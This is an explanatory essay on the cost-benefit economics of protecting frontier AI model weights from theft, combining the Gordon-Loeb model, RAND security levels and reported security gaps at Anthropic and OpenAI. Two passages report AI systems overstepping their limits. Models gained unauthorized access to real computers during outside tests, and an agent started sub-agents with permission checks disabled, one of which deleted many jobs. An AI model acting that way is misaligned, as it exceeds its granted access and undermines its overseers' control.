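The delayed features could have cost far more. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, or almost 3 percent a week. If the pause delayed all of that growth by one week, it reduced third-quarter revenue by about $470 million. That assumption is extreme, because revenue can also grow when customers buy more of a company's existing products. The rapid growth suggests that the pause did no serious commercial harm, although nobody knows how much faster Anthropic would have grown without it.

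### A trial run for isolation

Anthropic has also been testing how its researchers would work under much stricter rules. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a deadline of May 15, 2026, for the first phase of this project. On May 5 the company moved the deadline to September 30 so that the people involved could help strengthen its defenses more broadly. It also wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

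The next report, on October 19, was more encouraging. Anthropic had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and looked at which changes would take longest to prepare. Most of the effort had gone into trial environments where it could run its normal work and measure the lost productivity. It planned to put systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

Anthropic didn't publish the productivity loss it measured, and the trial didn't focus on the matching physical security. So the results may show what it's like to work without the internet, but not in a guarded room with a second person present. The company's more hopeful tone in October is decent evidence that isolation is technically possible for some work, but not that researchers could do all their work that way and keep up with competitors.

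### How much time and how many billions?

In 2025 Nevo proposed a national program to make SL5 possible over two to three years. Smaller pilots, which could run models but not train large ones, would come before full-scale SL5 data centers owned by the government. Nevo thought the full-scale data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars and were unlikely to be built without government support.

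That is the most specific published price, but it's still very rough. Nevo didn't say how much of the money would pay for security rather than for the chips, power and buildings that any large AI data center needs. For a $30 billion data center, security would add $3 billion if it raised the cost by 10 percent, or $15 billion if it raised the cost by half. The estimate also leaves out the effect on research.

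There are more estimates of the time needed. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the Task Force wanted US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years, though she thought the work needed to happen in one or two. She guessed that the effort was starting about three years late but could still succeed. The March 2026 draft aims for developers to have the buildings, equipment and staff ready by 2028 or 2029, so that they could switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to.

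Thiergart and colleagues set these dates as goals. Besides the question of vetting, they say they don't know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, or whether long-distance connections can ever be safe from the best-equipped states. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The group is now building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training program.

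RAND has become more optimistic about SL5. In 2024 it wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." In August 2026, its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argued that builders could already use proven technology to make SL5 facilities for running trained models. These facilities would use devices that let data flow in only one direction, and engineers would prove mathematically that key parts behaved as designed.

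The facilities in the newer claim would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They could protect a finished model that the government uses for a few important jobs, but they wouldn't suit researchers who change their software every day or a business with millions of customers.

Nobody has published a comparable price for SL4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that its shielded rooms, travel rules and programs for watching insiders need significant lead time. They thought the accredited buildings required at SL5 could take years to complete, and advised companies that might need either level to start planning now.

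### Does the bill get smaller if you plan ahead?

Supporters of stronger security can reply that much of this expense is a one-time cost. A company that builds a shielded room may use it for decades. Including the shielding in the original plans is also cheaper than rebuilding a data center full of working machines. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that building in security from the start is simpler, more cost-effective and sometimes the only way to do it.

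The reply is convincing for buildings and chips. If security added $3 billion to the cost of that $30 billion data center and the building lasted ten years, the company would pay about $300 million a year for it, before interest. Developers are also building many data centers now, and they would lose the chance to include these features if they waited.

Delay can also worsen the loss of productivity. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a company's security chief, argues that engineers would suffer more if the company waited until security became critical and then forced hastily built measures on them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks while it built better monitoring, after its models gained unauthorized access to real computers during outside tests. The problem was containing models rather than stopping thieves,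 but the pause shows how a late fix can stop work that an earlier one might only have slowed.

But planning ahead doesn't remove recurring costs. The second person in the secure room still has to be paid. The draft standard calls for new background checks every 13 months for people with the most sensitive jobs. If compartments made a $10 billion research program 12 percent less productive, they would cost $1.2 billion a year, four times the yearly cost of the secure building in the example above.

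The Task Force's plan avoids this by having a developer pay for the buildings and equipment early and put off the restrictions on its researchers until it decides it needs them. Nevo, who also favors creating the option first, argued that doing so wouldn't in itself slow AI progress. The developer would still pay for something it might never use, and it wouldn't have SL5 protection until it imposed the restrictions.

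Some controls help people work. Google's BeyondCorp, for example, made remote work easier. When Anthropic began adding digital signatures to the text passing between its internal systems, it caught an extremely rare, harmless error it might otherwise have missed. Clear records of who changed what can help engineers find ordinary bugs as well as intruders. These benefits come from well-organized computer systems, and it's hard to see how a travel ban or a rule against talking to other teams could make research faster.

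## How much protection pays for itself

A company that cares only about profit will accept these costs as long as they prevent larger losses. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out where such a company should stop. Their model has become the usual starting point for research on security budgets. It uses four quantities:

- L is the loss, in dollars, if a thief succeeds.
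- v is the chance of a successful theft, over a year for example, if the company spends nothing more on security.
- z is what the company spends on new security, on top of what it already has.
- S(z, v) is the chance of theft that remains after the company has spent z.

Without new spending, the company expects to lose v × L on average. Spending z lowers that to S(z, v) × L, so the company gains

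[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of theft by less than the dollar before it. The company therefore has no commercial reason to spend more once the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

### The 37 percent rule

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result covers two families of curves that relate security spending to the probability of a breach. In both, the most profitable amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss expected without that spending. A company that expects to lose $10 million should therefore spend at most $3.7 million on prevention.

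The reason is easiest to see when every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Then S = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how much protection a dollar buys, and the best spending is ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. The share is zero when x is 1, rises to 1/e when x is about 2.7, and then falls. The company spends little or nothing when security does little for the money, and it also spends a small share when security works very well, because a small amount then removes most of the risk.

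Gordon and Loeb also found that a company may sensibly leave its most exposed secrets unprotected. In one of their examples, a company could lose $400,000 in a breach, and information that is very easy to steal costs more to protect. The company spends nothing on protection if the chance of a breach is below about 10 percent, because there is little risk to remove, or above about 70 percent, because spending would reduce the risk too little to be worth the money.

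In September 2026, Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* reported that the researchers who developed the model still recommend its rule, generally advising companies facing AI-driven attacks to cap security budgets at 37 percent of expected losses.

### One company, two kinds of thief

A simple curve from the other family shows how the limit depends on the thief:

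S = v/(az + 1)

Here a is the productivity of security spending. With money in billions of dollars, a = 1 means that the first $1 billion halves the chance of theft. With a = 0.04, halving it takes $25 billion. The last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss when avL/(az + 1)² = 1, so the best spending is

z* = (√(avL) − 1)/a

if avL is greater than 1, and zero otherwise.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. In each row, the thief has a 40 percent chance of success in a year if the company spends nothing more on security. Theft by rivals or criminals threatens $50 billion of the company's profits, and security works well against them. Theft by a state that wants the model for secret use would cost the company only $5 billion, since the state would take no customers, but it would cost society as a whole $500 billion. Security spending also does much less to reduce the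 risk of theft by a state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

| Thief and loss counted | L | a | Loss prevented by the first dollar | Best spending (z*) | Chance of theft that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals and criminals, private loss | $50 billion | 1 | $20 | $3.47 billion | 9% |
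| A state, private loss | $5 billion | 0.04 | 8 cents | Nothing | 40% |
| A state, social loss | $500 billion | 0.04 | $8 | $45.7 billion | 14% |

The company spends $3.47 billion on security against rivals and criminals, which lowers its expected loss from $20 billion to about $4.5 billion.

The company spends nothing on protection against the state, because each dollar prevents slightly less loss than the one before. If the first dollar prevents only 8 cents of loss, no amount of spending pays for itself. The company would start to spend only if its own loss from the theft passed $62.5 billion. Just below that figure, it would expect to lose almost $25 billion a year to the state and still spend nothing to prevent it.

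Many security measures work against every thief, so the $3.47 billion the company spends to stop rivals and criminals also lowers the state's chance of stealing the model from 40 percent to about 35 percent. If the company also counts theft by the state when it sets its budget, it spends about $140 million more.

Spending $45.7 billion on protection would be worthwhile for the public because it would lower the expected social loss by $129 billion a year. But the company's own expected loss would fall by only $1.3 billion, so its shareholders would be about $44 billion worse off.

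### The gap between private and public interest

In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the model to include outsiders' losses, in an article in the University of Maryland report *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou explain in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) that the change is small. To find the best spending for society, they replace the company's loss with the combined loss of the company and everyone else.

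On the illustrative curve, the risk left at the best level of spending is proportional to 1/√L. Suppose a theft costs outsiders three times as much as it costs the company. The total loss is then four times the company's own, so the company leaves twice as much risk as would be best for everyone. That gap is moderate, but it applies only if the company's own loss is large enough to justify the first dollar of spending. Otherwise, the company provides none of the extra protection the public needs.

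*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a related gap for ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. Its analysis uses a curve from the same family as Gordon and Loeb's and leaves out catastrophic risks. A company that sells access to a model may spend too little on making it safe, because its business customers keep part of the benefit. However, competition among those customers tends to raise their own safety spending, so the market doesn't always produce too little safety.

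Gordon and Loeb also wrote that their model was not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, because it assumes that people care only about average results. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. The $45.7 billion may therefore be too low an estimate of what the public should want, even if every other number in the example were right.

### Buying security in steps

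A company can't buy security one dollar at a time. Half of a shielded room lets the signals out, and a network with one forgotten connection to the internet isn't isolated. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2020), in *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model*, adapted the model to a US government framework with four tiers of security management. A company should move up a tier only if the expected loss it avoids is at least as large as the extra cost. In other words, L must be at least

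(extra cost of the step) ÷ (fall in the chance of theft)

RAND's security levels work as steps in the same way. Suppose a developer is at SL2, faces the losses in the earlier example, and is the only one hurt when rivals or criminals steal its model. The costs and chances below are again invented.

| Step | Extra cost a year | Chance of theft by rivals and criminals | Chance of theft by a state | Private loss avoided | Social loss avoided |
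|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 to SL3 | $1 billion | Falls from 40% to 8% | Falls from 40% to 38% | $16.1 billion | $26 billion |
| SL3 to SL4 | $4 billion | Falls from 8% to 3% | Falls from 38% to 20% | $3.4 billion | $92.5 billion |
| SL4 to SL5 | $15 billion | Falls from 3% to 2% | Falls from 20% to 4% | $1.3 billion | $80.5 billion |

The company buys SL3 and stops, although the public would gain from going on to SL4 and then SL5. The decision about SL4 is close. It would break even if a theft by a rival cost the company $62 billion instead of $50 billion, and buying it would also give the public much better protection from states. SL5 would break even only if a theft by a rival cost about $1.4 trillion, roughly four-fifths of what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

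A company that makes only some of the improvements needed to reach a higher security level can waste its money, especially against a state. Suppose a state has ten equally good ways to steal the weights, and reaching SL4 means closing all ten at $400 million each. A company that closes nine has spent $3.6 billion, and the state can still steal the weights the tenth way. RAND's finding that strong defenses in one place don't make up for weak ones elsewhere gives this some support, though a real attacker would find some routes harder than others.

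This also complicates the rule that a company should stop if the first dollar doesn't pay for itself. If closing all ten routes would save the company $6 billion, the whole step is worth its $4 billion cost, even though the first nine projects achieve nothing alone. A manager who approves projects one at a time would reject all ten, so the company has to judge the step as a whole. Some companies probably fail to do this and stop too early, even by their own standards.

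New business can also help pay for a step up in security. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a company with a 30 percent chance of losing $72.6 million. Its best security budget is $4.6 million, and the top tier costs $7 million. The company should still choose the top tier if that would bring in at least $640,000 from customers who insist on it.

But customers may be satisfied with a low level of security. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) studies a Japanese government plan to rate companies' security from three to five stars. In the paper's simulations, companies earn three stars so that buyers won't exclude them, and some then stay there. Generous subsidies for the three-star rank can make this worse by weakening the reason to earn a fourth. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap."

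### Is 37 percent really the ceiling?

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37 percent rule only for their two families of curves and left open whether it held for others. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found curves that meet all of their original conditions but make it worthwhile to spend up to 50 percent of the expected loss. By dropping one technical condition, about how smoothly the curve bends, he raised that share arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

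In Willemson's extreme case, risk falls in nearly a straight line as security spending rises. Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million, every dollar of security removes the same amount of risk, and $9.9 million removes all of it. Each dollar then prevents slightly more than a dollar of expected loss, so the company spends the full $9.9 million, or 99 percent of what it expected to lose.

Two mathematicians later proved, independently, that the rule holds for every "log-convex" curve, according to *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023). On such a curve, no dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A company closing the state's ten routes is on a very different curve, because the last $400 million removes far more risk than the rest of the spending. Gordon and Loeb also pointed out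 that the rule assumes no new fixed costs, and the higher security levels require many. The rule is therefore least reliable for protection against states.

A weaker rule holds whatever the shape of the curve. A company that cares only about average profit never spends more on protection than the loss it expects, since it can't save more than that. In the example, the company's expected loss to the state is 40 percent of $5 billion, or $2 billion, a year, so it would never spend more than that each year to stop the state alone. A company that feared ruin might pay more, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. But a loss of $5 billion wouldn't ruin a company with more than $100 billion on hand.

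Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company could bring the chance of theft as close to zero as it liked by spending enough. If the skeptics among RAND's experts are right about the most capable states, some risk will remain however much the company spends, which gives it even less reason to start spending. Gordon and Loeb noted that the 37 percent rule would still hold for their curves if some risk remained.

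### When the thief responds

In the original model, the thief does nothing in response to the company's defenses. Ebel and Mitra added an attacker who does respond. The company chooses its security first, which gives each attempt a chance s of success. The attacker then makes as many attempts as are worthwhile, paying c for each and hoping for a prize G. It gives up completely only if s is no higher than

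1 − e^(−c/G)

Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching that point the "price of deterrence." A gang that spends $1 million per attempt to get a $20 million ransom gives up when its chance of success falls to about 4.9 percent. A government that spends $10 million per attempt to steal a model worth $5 billion to it keeps trying until its chance falls to 0.2 percent.

With these figures, the earlier example changes if its percentages describe single attempts instead of whole years. If the company spent $3.47 billion, the gang would still find it worthwhile to try several times and would have a 47 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The company does better to spend $7.2 billion, which is enough to make the gang stop trying. So a thief who adapts can more than double the amount a company is willing to spend on security.

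Deterring the government would cost about $5 trillion, and the company would still spend nothing. Even the $45.7 billion that seemed best for the public would achieve very little, because the government would respond with about 28 attempts, costing around $280 million in total, and would almost certainly succeed. The public should pay for that level of protection only if the remaining 14 percent chance of theft already accounts for everything the government might do in response.

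That result is too pessimistic about real attacks, because Ebel and Mitra treat attempts as independent. A failed attempt can expose the attacker's tools and show the company what to fix. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any plan that only makes theft by a state somewhat harder.

In Ebel and Mitra's model, the company either pays the full price of deterrence, spends something less, or spends nothing. A small change in its starting position can switch it from one to another. In one of their examples, both the company's loss and the attacker's prize are $100,000, and an attempt costs $10,000. As the system becomes easier to break into, the company suddenly goes from paying for full deterrence to paying nothing. Ebel and Mitra also found that the company's best level of spending can approach the entire loss L, because theft is almost certain if the attacker keeps trying. For the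 company facing a state, that raises the most it could sensibly spend from $2 billion to $5 billion a year, which is still far less than the public has at stake.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, also found that a responsive attacker raises the best level of spending on defense. In his model, the attacker invests in AI tools that make the company's defenses less effective. But he conjectures that companies may then spend too much on defending themselves, because some of the money only diverts attackers to other companies, and too little on sharing what they know about attacks, which would help everyone. He hasn't proved this for a market with many companies. The conjecture fits the case of a state that targets whichever developer has the weakest security.

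A company can also spend on recovering from a break-in instead of preventing one. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies that choice for AI systems that attackers try to trick or take over. Depending on the costs, the company may do best to pay for finding weaknesses early, quick repairs afterward, both or neither. In the paper's simulations, faster repairs could shorten a break-in without making it less likely. That helps when a chatbot is misbehaving, but it helps against weight theft only if the copying is slow enough to interrupt. A limit on how fast data can leave the building is therefore worth more if someone is watching the connection.

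### The numbers nobody has

To apply any of these models to a real developer, someone has to fill in v, a and L.

There is almost no track record from which to estimate v, the chance of theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although weights had leaked. If five developers had each gone three years without a theft, their record would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with any yearly chance up to about 18 percent. On the illustrative curve, a company that faced an 18 percent chance of a $50 billion theft by rivals should spend $2 billion on protection, and one that faced a 1 percent chance should spend nothing. Such a record can't distinguish between these two cases, and it would leave out any theft that nobody discovered.

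The productivity of spending, a, is even harder to estimate. A developer can hire a team to attack its systems before and after an improvement and compare the results, which works fairly well for the attacks a gang might use. But the test can't show how much the improvement would hinder an intelligence service with methods the team has never seen. Willemson noted that there was no reason to think Gordon and Loeb's curves matched any real case, and nobody has since published a measured curve for an AI developer.

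The private loss, L, ranges from nothing to more than $100 billion, depending on who steals the model and what they do with it. The loss to outsiders is even less certain, because most of it would come from wars, repression or attacks that haven't happened. Maryland Smith Research lists breach probabilities, catastrophic losses, the productivity of spending and harm to outsiders among the persistent problems of security budgeting, so ordinary companies face them too, though they have thousands of past break-ins to learn from.

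These quantities also change quickly. Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, but a stolen model loses commercial value within months, while some defenses take years to build. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and finds that a company expecting a major change in technology may do best to spend less now. A developer that expects AI to make secure software much cheaper next year has a reason to wait, even if a spy could break in before then.

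Better estimates of v alone wouldn't change the company's decision to spend nothing on protection against the state. In the example, the first dollar prevents 8 cents of private loss when the chance of theft is 40 percent, and it would prevent only 20 cents if theft were certain. At a 40 percent chance, the first dollar would pay for itself if L and a were both about three and a half times as high. Current evidence about thefts by states isn't precise enough to rule that out.

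## Where leading developers have stopped, and why

In the worked example, a company that cares only about profit buys SL3 and stops. Two leading developers seem to be at about the same point. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal relays that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below SL3. The companies could keep out criminal gangs but were highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states.

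Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, was harsher. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3," a level well below what it takes to stop a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security didn't match what they say about the dangers of AI. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her as saying that they "could do a lot more" and that someone should require them to.

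### How far to trust the ratings

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't easily tell whether two people really have to approve each use of the weights, or whether anyone checks the alarms at night. But a reviewer without that access may miss weaknesses as easily as safeguards, so the true rating could be lower or higher.

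The public evidence for the ratings is also thin. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times story, and neither company immediately answered its questions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that each rating applies to the company as a whole. A company may guard an unreleased model better than one it sells.

Neuberger's agreement with RAND's scale isn't fully independent, because RAND thanked her for contributing to the 2024 study that introduced it. RAND also thanked Jason Clinton and Vijay Bolina, then the chief information security officers of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the scale wasn't new to those companies when it was published.

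*Closing the AI Security Gap*, published before the newspaper's story, also rated frontier developers at roughly SL3. The best support for the ratings comes from Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's protections leave out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, 2026, covers February to July and has an appendix on weight security. In that appendix, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it designed its protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders, and states that string together several unknown software flaws, out of scope. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of stopping those attackers.

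According to Faisal, Anthropic also said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, though it said it was investing heavily to improve. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so by its own account the company had spent more than a year selling models that it had not protected well enough.

The scope is slightly narrower than RAND's definition of SL3, because RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders too. If a sophisticated insider could beat Anthropic's defenses, "just below SL3" is a fair description of them, and a reviewer could reach that conclusion without seeing any internal system.

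Anthropic listed ten controls. Staff log in with hardware security keys on approved devices, and privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. Two people must approve access to the weights. The company divides its network into segments, restricts where in the cloud it stores files, and rejects privileged commands from unapproved locations. Only programs on an approved list can run. A limit on outgoing bandwidth slows anyone copying a large file, and a central monitoring system looks for unusual activity.

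Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of these ten controls and didn't say which six. This secrecy makes sense because the details could help a thief, but it leaves the public unable to tell the strong controls from the weak ones.

All ten controls help against a criminal gang or a dishonest competitor, and none requires shielded rooms, government clearances or an office without internet access. A company that cared only about profit might adopt much the same controls.

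Anthropic expects protecting its models from theft to get harder. It keeps adding computers from different providers, some with less mature security. Its models are also improving faster than its defenses, and better models attract more capable thieves. And when it makes its models harder to copy through legitimate access, for example by checking customers' identities or blocking distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

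A defense that a developer buys to protect its revenue can make stealing the model's weights more tempting. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to a copier, who can get $700 million of that value through distillation. Stealing the weights would add only $300 million. If the developer's detectors cut the value of distillation to $200 million, stealing the weights would add $800 million.

### What other developers aim for

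The other leading developers have published targets in their safety policies, which they revise from time to time. The table gives the targets in versions from 2025.

| Developer | Policy and date | Stated target for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Layered defenses, limited access and outside audits for models with "High" capability; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified strong enough controls. No RAND level |
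| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | About SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for models that could automate it |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | For models with "critical" risk, access for a few experts and protection against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
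| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Enough security to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state |

Only Google DeepMind named a security level meant to stop theft by states, and it reserved that level for models that could automate AI research. xAI set its security target almost exactly at the level that profit alone would justify. Meta went further and wrote a commercial limit into its policy, under which a protection can be technically possible but not "commercially practicable."

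In these statements of intent, no developer in the table was promising in 2025 to protect its current models from the most capable states. The statements don't show how secure any of the four companies is.

### Why a match doesn't prove the cause

The prediction and the record match, but that does not prove that the developers stopped because further protection would be unprofitable. The worked example used invented costs and probabilities, and a somewhat larger potential loss to rivals would have made SL4 worth buying too.

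Companies might also stop near SL3 for other reasons. SL4 might not be feasible yet at any price, the companies might be short of skilled people and time, or their managers might misjudge the threat.

Suppose someone starts out giving the profit explanation and these three alternatives a 25 percent chance each. They think a rating near SL3 was 60 percent likely if profit sets the limit, and 50 percent likely under each of the others. Learning the rating should raise their confidence in the profit explanation only to about 29 percent. To become much more confident, they would need evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

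### If profit sets the limit

A company motivated by profit can be expected to guard against thieves who would take its customers, but not against other thieves. Anthropic's list of attackers and xAI's target both fit this pattern well. A profit-driven company can also be expected to tighten its security after a loss it can see, as several developers did when competitors began copying their models through distillation.

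A developer should also buy more protection as it has more to lose. On the illustrative curve from the worked example, raising the potential loss to rivals from $5 billion to $50 billion raises the best level of security spending from about $410 million to $3.47 billion. Anthropic's business grew many times over between May 2025 and August 2026. It added controls during that time but still left sophisticated insiders and states out of scope.

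The profit explanation could still be right, because security comes in steps, and a company can grow a lot before the next step pays for itself. But this makes the explanation harder to test, because its defenders can always suppose that SL4 costs slightly more than the company's current losses would justify.

The drawbacks of the missing protections are also consistent with developers stopping where further security would no longer be profitable. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models.

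However, profit can't easily explain why a company would stop short of SL3. In the worked example, moving from SL2 to SL3 costs $1 billion a year and saves the company $16.1 billion. Even if the real saving were a tenth of that, a selfish owner should still move to SL3. If Rosen is right that neither company has reached it, something besides the commercial limit must explain why.

### Could they reach SL4 if they wanted to?

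SL4 does not appear to be impossible for now. If it were, developers would probably have done nearly everything short of it, and the experts who know them best would probably say that more money wouldn't help. Neuberger and Rosen say nearly the opposite. Most of the measures Rosen lists are familiar from government and defense work, and she warns about how much they would slow the companies down.

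RAND also now considers SL5 already achievable for running finished models. SL4 is an easier standard, so it must be achievable for that narrow purpose too, though it may still be impossible for a research laboratory or a business with millions of customers.

Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer meets the higher bar would be equally true if every developer could meet it but none wanted to pay for it, so it doesn't show that the bar is impossible to meet.

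Some SL4 measures depend on specialized hardware and shielded buildings that take a long time to prepare. A company that ordered them in the summer of 2026 couldn't have had them by December, whatever it paid, but one that ordered them in May 2024, when RAND published its scale, might have. So SL4 may well have been infeasible in December 2026, but partly because of what the companies had decided earlier.

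In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish argued that the companies were not yet secure enough but that the problem could be solved with work. He knew what that work involved because he had been on Anthropic's security team, though he has since made a career of warning about AI.

The difficulty of SL4 also can't explain missing pieces of SL3, which RAND and its experts considered well within a company's reach.

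### Too few people and too little time

A company that is short of staff will probably leave some easy holes open for months because nobody has got around to fixing them. Its security will probably improve quickly when it moves people onto the work, and keep improving as new specialists arrive.

Plenty of easy holes remain. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. Three years later, friendly hackers testing Anthropic's defenses used flaws in other companies' products to get into its Slack, the commercial chat service its staff use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both still build mainly on Slack because nobody has the time to figure out something better, though that reason is one commentator's guess. Many algorithmic insights end up in chat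 messages, so a company that cared only about its secrets would have good reason to make time to find an alternative.

Anthropic's August report also describes a case involving the company's own AI agents. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

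Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented this, though according to the blogger's summary, its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. Reviewing the old instructions would not have been expensive, so the failure to do so looks much more like inattention than a decision that the fix wasn't worth the money.

The company also improved quickly once it reassigned product engineers in April 2026, and most of them were back in their old jobs by early summer.

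But that episode also weakens the idea that staff were unavailable, because Anthropic had the engineers all along and was using them to build products. If an engineer earns $1 million a year but would bring in $3 million by working on a new feature, having him work on security costs the company $3 million. In a fast-growing company, everyone's time is expensive in this way, which makes security more expensive and lowers the commercial limit. The staff shortage explanation is therefore partly the profit explanation, with the higher cost of labor included.

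The two explanations lead to different predictions. A shortage should ease as the companies hire and train people, and their ratings should then rise. If a developer with a full security team is still near SL3 in 2028, a shortage will be a poor explanation for its rating.

### Do managers know what they face?

Managers at leading developers have spoken about spies and hired people who know how they work, which suggests that they take the threat seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes another Financial Times investigation, from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, its head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, who once ran the NSA, sits on its board.

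Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council that includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

The companies also have specific reasons to worry. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have drawn the industry's attention to spying. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees.

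Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Turnstiles and closed buildings keep out corporate spies as well as foreign agents, so a company could want them for purely commercial reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter asking leaders to make defense against AI-enabled hacking "an immediate leadership priority," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). The letter is about hacking in general, so a manager could sign it without thinking much about stolen weights.

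Still, it is hard to believe that these managers have overlooked foreign intelligence services. A company that lists states as out of scope has thought about them. Neuberger's complaint points the same way. Executives who misjudged the danger would play it down, but these executives describe it vividly and, in her view, spend too little on it. People behave like that when much of the danger falls on somebody else. (Her view of the spending is hard to check, since the companies don't publish their security budgets.)

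Managers can take spies seriously and still misjudge where spies might get in. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw in one of Anthropic's platforms to get an access key. The contractors used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic blocked this access the day it learned of it, and nobody reached the weights.

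The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that an earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface." Filters meant to block dangerous biological questions had been off on those platforms for 11 months, and the setting that turned them off had also turned off the logging of what they would have caught. A bigger budget wouldn't necessarily have helped, because nobody knew there was a problem.

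Mistakes like these could explain why a company falls a little short of SL3, but not why it would decline to aim for SL4.

Of the four explanations, profit best explains which attackers the companies don't try to defend against. Shortages of time and attention better explain the gaps below SL3. The difficulty of SL4 also matters, mostly because nobody started early. All three probably contribute, but outsiders can't tell how much each does without seeing which projects security teams requested and managers rejected.

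### Anthropic postpones its next model

One recent decision fits the profit explanation less well. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and alignment means making a model behave as its developer intends.) Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research.

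If new models drove all of Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026, delaying that growth by six weeks would have cost the company about $2.6 billion in quarterly revenue.

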